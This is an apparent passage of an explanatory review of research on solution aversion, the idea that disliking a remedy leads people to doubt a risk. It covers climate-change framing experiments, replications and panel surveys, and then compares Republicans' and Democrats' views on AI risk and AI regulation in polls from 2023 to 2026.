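The review is most relevant to solution aversion where it covers subgroups. Of the 97 experiments that tested whether a frame affected some people more than others, 85 produced at least one significant difference, but researchers rarely calculated whether their samples were large enough to detect one. Fesenfeld and colleagues also warn of omitted interaction bias, in which researchers attribute a reaction to one trait when it depends on something else.

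Suppose reading about regulation lowers belief in warming by 20 points among people who own small businesses, whatever their party, and has no effect on anyone else. If 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats own such a business, belief will fall by 6 points among Republicans and by 2 among Democrats. Researchers who analyze only party will wrongly attribute the 4-point difference to it. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. Researchers have to measure other traits, such as business ownership, and allow the effect of the message to vary with each.

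An ordinary regression becomes unreliable when it includes many traits, so Fesenfeld and colleagues used a method that shrinks weakly supported effects toward zero. They applied it to ten published experiments that compared partisans, and the partisan differences often disappeared. The differences by party and free-market ideology in the 2014 studies might also disappear under this method.

### Replications of related ideas

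Researchers have retested several related ideas about how the way a remedy is presented affects people's response to an environmental problem. One is that the mere availability of a remedy makes a frightening problem easier to accept. In 2011, Feinberg and Willer reported that dire warnings made people who strongly believe in a just world more skeptical of climate change when the message offered no solution, and less skeptical when it did. People who think the world is basically fair may find it hard to believe in a catastrophe that nobody can prevent.

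The 2011 result complicates any test of solution aversion in which the control group reads about no remedy. If people in that group deny the forecast because it sounds hopeless, offering even a disliked regulation might raise belief, and researchers could miss how much the dislike lowers it. Giving the control group a politically neutral remedy to read about would avoid this.

The original researchers also doubted the evidence. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) described the first studies as underpowered, meaning too small to detect effects reliably, and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total. Their summary includes no results, so the 2011 finding remains unconfirmed.

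A second idea comes from system justification theory. In 2010, Feygina and colleagues reported that people who strongly defend the existing social order were normally less willing to act for the environment, but not when a message presented environmental protection as patriotic and as a way to preserve the American way of life. The evidence came from 41 students at New York University.

Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 567 American adults, using the same ten questions about intentions to protect the environment. In the original, the benefit of the patriotic message grew by 0.95 points on a nine-point scale for each extra point of system justification. In the replication it grew by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.24. That rules out an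 effect close to the original estimate, but the estimate was so imprecise that the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

The message did affect who signed petitions. Among people with a strong tendency to defend the system, 49% signed most of the seven petitions after reading the patriotic message, compared with 34% in the original control condition. Among people with a weak tendency, the figures were 47% and 61%. The message seems to have discouraged critics of the system about as much as it encouraged defenders. Similarly, the geoengineering story raised one group's trust in a climate study and lowered the other's. In further checks, the benefit was reliable only among people who defended the system extremely strongly.

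Kim and colleagues also added a group that read nothing. The original control group had read a passage about how much people's lives depend on their country, and the other group had read the same passage with extra sentences about patriotism. In the group that read nothing, people who defended the system were less willing to act, as the theory predicts. The passage about dependence may have weakened this link in both of the other groups, hiding part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

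Kim and colleagues describe a larger test of the same idea that did measure belief. In this study, conducted in 63 countries, a message about protecting one's way of life increased belief in climate change by 0.85% and support for climate policy by 0.74%. Belief rose among both liberals and conservatives, but support for policy rose only among liberals, and conservatives put less effort into a tree-planting task.

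Other researchers had tried to persuade conservatives to support environmental protection by describing it in terms of conservative moral values. FORRT's record for *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* lists one preregistered replication of this approach, by Voit and colleagues in 2026, and classes it as a failure. The conservative wording did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes and intentions in either of their two studies.

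Messages that appeal to the past have a mixed record. FORRT's page on *Past-focused temporal communication overcomes conservatives' resistance to liberal political ideas* lists one successful replication of the claim that conservatives respond better to liberal ideas when a message focuses on the past. Two other large replications on the environment found little consistent benefit.

None of these results refutes solution aversion. The moral-framing studies changed the wording of an appeal, while Campbell and Kay changed the remedy itself. A conservative might recognize patriotic language about a carbon tax as a tactic but sincerely prefer a market in green technology. Still, the failures make it less plausible that a few well-chosen sentences can remove a political divide over climate change, as many commentators concluded from the 2014 paper.

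### A motive that did not change beliefs

Solution aversion rests on the assumption that people change their beliefs about a risk when the truth would be inconvenient. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested a version of this assumption with 4,000 American adults. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data, so a null result would still have been published.

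In one experiment, researchers let some participants cancel a $20 donation to fight climate change and keep the money, which gave them a selfish reason to doubt climate science. About 41% cancelled. The researchers then unexpectedly asked them how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activities are the main cause of global warming, and paid them for accuracy. A control group answered the same question after deciding how to divide $20 between two climate charities, so they had no selfish choice to excuse.

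Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected the tempted group to exaggerate scientists' doubts. Instead, its average guess was 33 scientists, compared with 36 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but its 95% interval extends only 0.8 scientists in the predicted direction. Even if the temptation changed only the answers of people who kept the money, their average exaggeration would have been at most about two scientists.

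Other participants chose between a video that followed the science and one that played down climate change. About half chose the slanted video whether or not they had been tempted with money (50% and 51%). In another condition, people saw the video and donation choices together, so they could plan to use the slanted video as an excuse for keeping the money. About 44% kept it, not significantly more than the 41% who did so without knowing about the videos. People with lower incomes, for whom $20 might be more tempting, did not react differently.

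The motive in this experiment was financial self-interest, along with the wish to feel decent after acting on it. Participants did not read about any regulation, and accepting the scientific consensus did not commit them to a larger government. A free-market conservative could keep the $20 and agree that scientists blame humans for climate change without feeling that any political belief was threatened. The result is therefore weak evidence against the ideological motive that Campbell and Kay proposed. Stoetzer and Zimmermann distinguish their test from research on party identity.

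The result is stronger evidence against the suggestion that cost alone can make people deny a problem. Keeping the $20 donation gave participants a small personal reason to play down the human role in warming, but they did not. However, $20 is trivial compared with years of higher fuel prices. Participants had also already secured the money when they answered, whereas someone who dreads a carbon tax may hope that doubt will help prevent it.

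Participants were asked what scientists think, which may also have affected the result. Someone who wants to deny a risk can report the consensus correctly and still believe the scientists are wrong. Payment for accuracy also gave people a reason to resist a convenient answer, whereas the 2014 warming experiment's reported questions about temperature and human causes carried no payment. A closer test of solution aversion would keep the large sample and the registered plan but replace the $20 with a remedy that some participants object to on principle.

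## Surveys on which comes first, disbelief or opposition to policy

People who doubt that climate change is dangerous are also more likely to oppose policies to slow it. This correlation has three simple explanations. Doubt may cause opposition, because someone who thinks the warming is imaginary has no reason to support a carbon tax. Opposition may cause doubt, which is solution aversion. Or both may come from elite cues, if party leaders attack the science and the tax together.

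A single survey, such as Campbell and Kay's first study, can't show which of these explanations is right, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as a remedy becomes well known.

| Explanation | What should happen when a remedy becomes prominent | What should change first |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt causes opposition | Belief in the risk stays the same unless people also learn something about the risk | Belief, then support for the policy |
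| Opposition causes doubt | Belief falls among people who dislike the remedy, even if their leaders accept the science | Support for the policy, then belief |
| Leaders cause both | Belief and support follow what leaders say, mostly among supporters who hear it | Leaders' statements, then both opinions |

The explanations can also combine. Leaders might turn their supporters against a carbon tax without mentioning the science, and the supporters might then start to doubt global warming because they dislike the tax. This would be solution aversion, but the leaders would have caused it.

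Some experimental evidence suggests that doubt causes opposition. *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which brief exposure to misinformation lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree about climate change. This tended to reduce their belief in human-caused warming and their support for action. But the effect of belief on support may be small, since the messages that raised belief in Rode and colleagues' pooled experiments hardly changed support for policy.

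Comparing countries doesn't settle which comes first. According to Australia's Science Channel (2018), researchers found that conservatives are more likely to deny climate change only where acting on it could badly damage a fossil fuel economy. Solution aversion could explain this, since the remedy costs more in those places. The article's explanation is that fossil fuel companies there have more reason to organize misinformation campaigns, with help from conservative politicians and media.

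### Republicans who accept the risk and reject the remedy

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports surveys of 1,056 Americans in 2014 and 1,065 in 2016. Participants rated their agreement with four statements: that climate change is happening, that humans are largely responsible, that it threatens people, and that cutting emissions would reduce it. The researchers counted people as believers if their average rating was above the neutral midpoint.

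By that measure, 70% of Republicans believed in climate change in 2014 and 63% in 2016, compared with 93% and 89% of Democrats. Republicans' belief was milder, averaging 0.78 in 2014 on a scale from −3 to 3, while Democrats averaged 1.90. The fall from 70% to 63% is not good evidence of a trend because, as Van Boven and colleagues note in *Reply to Weber (2018)*, different firms collected the two samples and the surveys asked different questions on other subjects.

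After answering the belief questions in 2014, each participant read about either cap-and-trade or a revenue-neutral carbon tax. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Under a revenue-neutral carbon tax, the government taxes emissions and cuts other taxes to compensate. Some participants, chosen at random, read that Democrats in the House of Representatives had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it. The rest read the reverse.

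Among Republicans, 39% opposed the policy when Democrats had proposed it (82 of 212 people) and 21% when Republicans had (46 of 221). The difference is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 26. Democrats also opposed the policy more often when the other party had proposed it (16%, compared with about 8% when their own party had).

Belief in climate change still strongly predicted support, accounting for 40% of the variation among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that solution aversion could be part of the reason. But many people's opinions on the policy didn't match their opinions on the problem. About 30% of Republicans were skeptical or undecided about climate change. Even if all of them opposed the Democratic proposals, roughly another 9% of Republicans must have believed in climate change and opposed the proposals anyway. The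 real share was probably larger, since the skeptics probably didn't all oppose them.

Disliking a remedy therefore doesn't always lead people to deny the problem. The dislike could still have weakened their belief, because a Republican whose average rating had fallen from 2 to 0.5 would count as a believer both times. The experiment can't show whether this happened, since everyone answered the belief questions before reading about the policy. Asking those questions afterwards would have tested whether a rival party's remedy lowers belief in the risk.

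The results also bear on why people dislike a remedy. Some conservatives favor the revenue-neutral tax because it doesn't enlarge the government, so free-market ideology should make it especially attractive to Republicans. Participants overall liked the tax slightly more than cap-and-trade (0.89 versus 0.56), but the preference was no stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. The sponsor made a larger difference, with Republicans' support averaging 0.67 for Republican proposals and −0.07 for Democratic ones.

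Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, has said that in the 1990s he called climate change "hooey" without looking into the science, because "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." He later accepted the science, but he voted against a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, calling it a big tax increase, and proposed a revenue-neutral carbon tax instead. His early disbelief fits the explanation based on party leaders, but in 2009 he rejected a remedy without denying the risk.

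People also respond to what they think others in their party believe, and they often guess wrongly. Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021), in *Is information enough?*, recruited 2,319 Republicans online. About 76% agreed that climate change is happening, but on average they guessed that only 54% of other Republicans did. In the 2014 experiment, people's guesses about how their own party would react statistically explained part of the sponsor's effect on their support. A party could therefore turn against a remedy partly because its members overestimate each other's opposition.

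### What happened when remedies became news

The campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, provides an early test of whether belief changed. The Clinton administration began the campaign on October 6, 1997. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, interviewed 688 Americans in the weeks before it and a separate sample of 725 just after it. They counted 12 television stories about global warming between July and September, and 224 between October and December.

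Overall, public belief barely changed. Before the campaign, 77% said the world's temperature had probably been rising, and afterwards 79% did. The margin of error on that change is about 4 points, so a large overall fall in belief is very unlikely. The share who wanted the US government to do "a great deal" or "quite a bit" about warming also changed little, from 59% to 57%.

These averages hid a growing division. Krosnick and colleagues found that strong Democrats came to endorse the administration's positions, while strong Republicans were less inclined to. The administration argued both that warming was real and that governments should limit it, so the division probably extended to the risk as well as the treaty.

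Solution aversion could have made Republicans more doubtful, but it can't explain why Democrats moved toward the administration. Cues from party leaders could explain both shifts. Clinton and Vice President Gore championed the cause in the same weeks that prominent Republicans expressed skepticism. A Republican who became more doubtful that fall may have been reacting to the treaty, to Gore, or to Republican politicians, and the surveys can't show which.

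Evidence about the 2009 cap-and-trade bill is much less precise. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had become a more important predictor of environmental concern, with an especially clear divide on global warming. People seemed to divide by party only as they learned more and became familiar with cues from political elites. This fits the idea that leaders shape both belief in the risk and opinions on policy, although people who follow politics closely will also have heard more about the remedies.

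Polls ten years apart can't isolate the effect of one bill. They also interview different people each time, so a party's average can change because its membership does. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans believe in climate change, and 20 of them leave the party because they dislike its climate policy. Of the 80 who remain, 50 are believers, so belief among Republicans has fallen from 70% to about 63% although nobody has changed their mind.

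McConnell (2022), in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, cites two studies that tracked elite cues more closely. One found that climate opinion was correlated with the parties' press releases about climate change, and the other that climate skepticism was correlated with news coverage of Democratic leaders' climate messages. Such coverage often concerns remedies too, so even this evidence doesn't fully separate dislike of the messenger from dislike of the policy.

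### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal was a proposal to combine clean energy with job guarantees and other social programs. It became famous so quickly that *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) called the episode a natural field experiment. In a Yale survey in December 2018, 82% of people had not heard of it, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?*. Yet 92% of Democratic voters and 64% of Republicans supported the package, as MPR News reported in *Climate wind shift?* (2018).

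By April 2019, 59% of registered voters had heard of the Green New Deal, and Republican support had fallen sharply. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports that support among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week fell 32 points in four months, to 22%. Among the 65% of Republicans who didn't regularly watch the channel, it fell from 71% to 56%. Together these figures imply a fall from about 65% to 44% among all Republicans. Gustafson and colleagues' earlier report, *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (2019), found that Democrats' support remained high and that opposition was especially strong among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the proposal.

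This pattern fits with people following elite cues, but the researchers conceded that regular Fox viewers may also be more interested in politics and have heard about the proposal elsewhere. Some Republicans may instead have learned more about what was in the package and disliked it.

McConnell's experiment gives stronger evidence that the name had become a cue. In early 2021, she surveyed 1,203 people in rural counties of the western United States. Calling a package of climate and social policies "the Green New Deal" lowered support by 9.1 percentage points, even when the question also described how climate change was affecting the region. Fewer than 1% of the people she tried to reach completed the survey, so the respondents may not represent the rural West, though this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two wordings.

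All of these changes are in support for the policy. Gustafson and colleagues tracked opinion of the Green New Deal, and a fall in its popularity is evidence of solution aversion only if belief in climate change fell as well. In 2021, 76% of the Republicans Pompeo and Serdarevic surveyed said that climate change is happening, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in belief. However, the participants were online volunteers, and without a matching figure from 2018, one can't rule out a modest fall.

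Questions that mention both the problem and the policy don't help much in establishing which comes first. In a fall 2019 survey from the Bucknell Institute for Public Policy's *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal* (2019), 55% of Republicans said the phrase "it is necessary to combat climate change" described the Green New Deal "not well at all". Some may have thought climate change wasn't happening, while others may have wanted to combat it with nuclear power instead.

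### When opposition spreads to the science

In *Reactions to policy action*, Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025) define backlash as an abrupt and forceful negative reaction that seeks to reverse a policy. In their view, it arises when a policy demands more than people feel able to accommodate. The demand may be economic, such as an unfair cost, or practical, such as giving up a car where there are no buses. It may also be cultural, when a policy seems to threaten people's political beliefs or identity.

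In France, a planned increase in the carbon tax set off the Yellow Vests protests of 2018 and 2019, at a time of growing inequality and distrust of elites. The government froze the tax and sought a climate policy that people would accept. Sweden's government abandoned a ban on installing new wood stoves after protests from people who valued the tradition of burning wood at home. Protesters in both countries had reasons to be angry whether or not they believed in climate change.

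Disputes over the science are more likely when a policy clashes with political beliefs. In Canada, conservative politicians attacked the national carbon price of 2018 as a "job-killing carbon tax", even though the government returned money to households. Jason Kenney, then an opposition leader in Alberta, said its opponents weren't indifferent to climate action. But a 2020 survey found that fewer than 30% of conservatives thought humans were the main cause of climate change, compared with more than 70% of supporters of progressive parties.

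Patterson and colleagues treat climate denial as one of the beliefs that can produce backlash, and they don't test whether backlash produces denial. Canadians were already divided over climate change before the carbon price, so the 2020 figures can't show that the policy made conservatives more skeptical. It might have done so by provoking backlash, which Patterson and colleagues argue threatens the credibility of a policy's supporters. If the same people are warning about the climate, their warnings may lose credibility too.

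Backlash can also change who leads a party. In Australia, the Senate defeated a proposed emissions trading scheme in 2009. McCrea, Leviston and Walker (2015) describe how politicians known for doubting human-caused climate change then took key positions in the opposition Liberal party. Liberal voters who became more skeptical after that may have been following their new leaders. In that case, opposition to a policy would have led to doubt about the science, even if no voter had denied the problem to avoid the remedy.

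### Following the same people over time

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so changes in a party's membership can't mislead researchers in the way described above. They can also show which opinion tends to change first. A common method, called a cross-lagged model, estimates two equations:

later doubt = a × earlier doubt + b × earlier opposition

later opposition = c × earlier opposition + d × earlier doubt

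If b is larger than d, measured on comparable scales, opposition predicts later doubt better than doubt predicts later opposition. One would expect this order if solution aversion were the main cause of the correlation.

McCrea, Leviston and Walker (2016) used this method in *Climate Change Skepticism and Voting Behavior*, but studied voting instead of opposition to a remedy. How people voted in an election influenced their later climate skepticism more than skepticism influenced their voting intentions. This counts against the idea that doubt about the science always comes first. But people vote for a party for many reasons, and afterwards they may adopt its leaders' view of the science as well as its view of climate policy.

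Longer panels can compare people with their own past, which removes the effect of differences between people that don't change, such as upbringing. Milfont, Sibley and Osborne (2025), in *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs*, analyzed 13 years of data from 72,910 people. When people supported hierarchy among social groups more than they usually did, their belief that climate change is real and human-caused later tended to fall. The influence also ran the other way, since a rise in climate belief tended to precede a fall in support for hierarchy. However, the study concerns general values and doesn't show how people reacted to any particular remedy.

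Researchers can also disagree about what these models show. A study of 356 college students concluded that a cross-lagged analysis didn't support the theory that people's views of the scientific consensus shape their own beliefs. In *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs*, van der Linden and Leiserowitz responded that evidence from the same kind of analysis contradicts that conclusion.

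Even a clear order of events doesn't establish a cause. Suppose a party leader gives a speech attacking both a carbon tax and climate science. Supporters turn against the tax within a week, because they had no firm opinion about it, but take three months to doubt the science. A survey one month after the speech finds only opposition to the tax, and a second at four months also finds doubt about the science. The model would show earlier opposition predicting later doubt, as solution aversion implies, although the speech caused both and neither opinion affected the other.

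Researchers could try to correct for this by measuring who heard the speech, but they would have to do the same for every other influence that might affect both opinions. They would learn more from a remedy that a party's leaders attacked while still endorsing the science. They could ask the same people, before and after the remedy became known, how much harm they expected if nobody acted. If those who disliked the remedy came to expect less harm, elite cues about the science would be a poor explanation. The surveys on Kyoto, cap-and-trade and the Green New Deal don't combine such a remedy with before-and-after interviews of the same people.

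## Surveys and experiments on AI risk and its remedies

A few years ago, Republicans worried more about artificial intelligence than Democrats did. If dislike of regulation made people doubt the dangers of AI, Republicans should have worried less, because they tend to have more faith in free markets. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that conservatives were less comfortable relying on AI, and attributed this to their seeing it as riskier. In the first of five studies, 400 people rated driverless cars and medical diagnosis by AI. For each standard deviation increase in social conservatism, people saw the cars as 0.22 standard deviations riskier on average, and the diagnoses as 0.14 riskier. The difference for AI in general was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

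The parties have since converged. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2023, the figures were 59% and 46%, and in 2021 the figure for Democrats was 31%.

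Solution aversion could explain the 9-point fall among Republicans if they had come to connect AI risk with regulation. They may instead have followed party leaders who favored AI, or become used to chatbots. Pew's question also covers much more than belief in a risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but fears it could cause a catastrophe might answer that they are equally concerned and excited.

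### Belief in a catastrophe

Questions about catastrophe come closer to measuring belief in the risk, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution in deploying AI, commissioned a poll of 1,001 voters. About three in four in both parties believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in an April 2025 national poll believed AI will threaten the future of humanity.

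Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% considered human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction likely left AI off their list. Anyone who measured belief in the risk by asking about priorities would have missed most of these people.

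Two polls from the fall of 2026 show a wider gap between the parties. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15 and sorted them by their 2024 presidential vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a match that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) emphasizes. With those who saw a significant or moderate risk included, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right.

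A month later, on October 9–13, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The margin of error was 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered, so the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

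The table also includes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Date | Belief or concern | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% | about 75% | Axios |
| April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | Eichen and colleagues |
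| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2026 | More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% | The Blaze |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

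The gap between Republicans and Democrats on catastrophe grows from zero to 16 points down the table, but this isn't a reliable trend because the pollsters asked different questions. Republicans in 2023 might also have been less likely than Democrats to call the risk "high" if asked.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked voters more than once whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In a poll that ended on October 5, 2026, 62% said it could. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. A stable total can hide a growing division, as it did during the Kyoto campaign in 1997. If belief in the risk had risen by 8 points among Democrats and fallen by 8 among an equal number of Republicans, the total would not have changed.

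The size of the partisan gap also depends on the danger in question. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, but 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Solution aversion could explain this difference, because the usual remedies for inequality involve taxes and public spending. It may also reflect the parties' disagreement about inequality, which long predates their opinions about AI.

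Ten months earlier, Democrats and Republicans had given similar answers about inequality. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which more than four in ten in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Either the parties moved apart quickly, or Republicans are more willing to predict that inequality will grow than to call it a high risk.

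### Support for remedies

Republicans support many specific safety rules about as much as Democrats do. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people about a form of licensing that would require companies to take safety measures and get approval from a government board before deploying an advanced model. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 74% of each party favored it, while 7% of all respondents preferred no regulation.

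The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025 and found that many were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Even so, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported government certification of AI systems, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025).

The parties differ more over regulation in general. In the April 2025 poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. Eichen and colleagues found that party no longer had a significant effect once they accounted for other characteristics, but these included ideology, so the result doesn't show that committed free marketeers want regulation as much as other people do. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation.

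Republicans may dislike the word "regulation" more than a particular rule, or the descriptions of the rules may have persuaded them. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey offered people a choice between mandatory standards that would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or to evade human control, and placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Someone who had never thought about AI and bioweapons would have learned of the danger from the description of the remedy.

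That survey also had only about 339 Republicans, recruited from volunteer online panels. If it had as many Democrats, the margin of error on a party gap is about 8 points when support is near 80%. The 5-point gap on mandatory standards could therefore be due to chance, but the true gap could also be larger.

| Date | Remedy | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Safety measures and approval by a government board | 74% | 74% | Transformer |
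| April 2025 | Strict government regulation | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
| July–August 2025 | Government certification of AI systems | 81% | 84% | RCR Wireless |
| June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| September 2026 | A pause in AI development (by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| October 2026 | Stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | CNA |

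Support for a pause varies greatly with the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Only 21% chose it over mandatory standards, but 63% chose it over no regulation. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. A slowdown is more popular than a complete stop. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of 1,277 adults thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in the same week wanted to stop AI completely.

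People also care about who would carry out a remedy. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. A person can want strict rules but doubt that the current government would write good ones. Republicans had just regained the presidency, so the American figures may reflect opinions of the administration more than opinions of regulation.

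*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026, found a similar division. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing (65% versus 56%) and export controls (72% versus 61%). An international treaty would therefore be more likely to provoke solution aversion among Republicans than safety testing by their own government.

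Some remedies, such as legal liability, need no new regulator. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. The survey also found strong support for regulating AI companies among both Trump and Harris voters. Liability leaves companies free to release a product but lets courts penalize them if it does damage, so it may appeal to conservatives who would object to a licensing board. None of the figures above concerns state control of AI development.

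### Questions that combine a risk with a remedy

The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with a single statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Some 84% agreed, including 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. People who fear losing control of AI but don't want Congress involved could not answer accurately, and they are the people solution aversion concerns.

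In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But similar shares of each party thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Republicans were more likely to stress competition with countries such as China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Many Republicans may have rejected "too fast" because they feared the consequences of slowing down, not because they thought AI was safe.

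Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems, is an even poorer guide to belief in the risk. The Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險* (2026) reports that 69% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers. A voter might want limits because of noise or higher electricity bills, without fearing AI.

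### How the pattern bears on solution aversion

In a June 2025 survey, Republicans were as concerned as Democrats about AI, and in other surveys majorities of Republicans agreed that AI threatens humanity. These results don't fit the strongest form of solution aversion, in which supporters of free markets would deny any risk that seems to require government action.

Many people also accept the risk without wanting the most drastic remedy. On the right, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause. So at least 17% saw that much risk but did not favor a pause, as did at least 14% on the left. Some of these people may prefer a different remedy, and others may be undecided.

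A weaker form of solution aversion could still be true. The effect requires people to connect a risk with a remedy, and many may not have done so for AI. In the December 2025 Fox poll, voters divided over whether the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. A conservative who expects companies to police themselves has no unwelcome remedy in mind when a pollster asks about the danger. By contrast, people who see climate change as a reason for carbon taxes have usually heard years of argument about them.

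Solution aversion also requires people to dislike the remedy. If 84% of Republicans support government certification, it gives most of them no motive to deny the risk. Their concern about AI would then not be evidence against solution aversion. Nor was the Democrats' steady belief in global warming in the 2014 experiment, since few of them objected to either proposal.

Averages by party can also hide an effect. Suppose 30% of Republicans strongly oppose regulation, and news about licensing lowers the share of these opponents who fear AI by 10 points but doesn't change other Republicans' views. The share of all Republicans who fear AI would fall by only 3 points, too little for most of these polls to detect. To find the effect, pollsters would need to report results separately for Republicans who dislike a particular remedy and those who don't.

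The October gap on extinction is the result that best fits solution aversion. Calls for a slowdown had been in the news for weeks, so more people may have connected the danger with a pause. But President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans who believe him would doubt the risk even if they had no opinion on any remedy. Without earlier answers to the same question from the same people, there is no way to tell whether Republicans changed their minds.

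### Beliefs about jobs

Research on jobs has linked people's beliefs about AI to the policies they favor. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar patterns of answers, and identified four types of belief. People who saw AI as a threat expected it to harm consumers and replace workers, and they preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt.

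These beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that politicians could easily exploit the differences. This division is compatible with Pew's finding of equal concern, because two people can be equally worried about AI for different reasons. One may fear unemployment, and the other that a chatbot will harm their children.

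People who expect AI to eliminate jobs have an obvious reason to support policies that delay the losses. But someone who dislikes restrictions on business might also convince themselves that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, which would be solution aversion. A single survey can't show whether the job forecast shaped the policy view or the reverse. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. If the researchers interview the same people each time, the project could show which opinion changes first.

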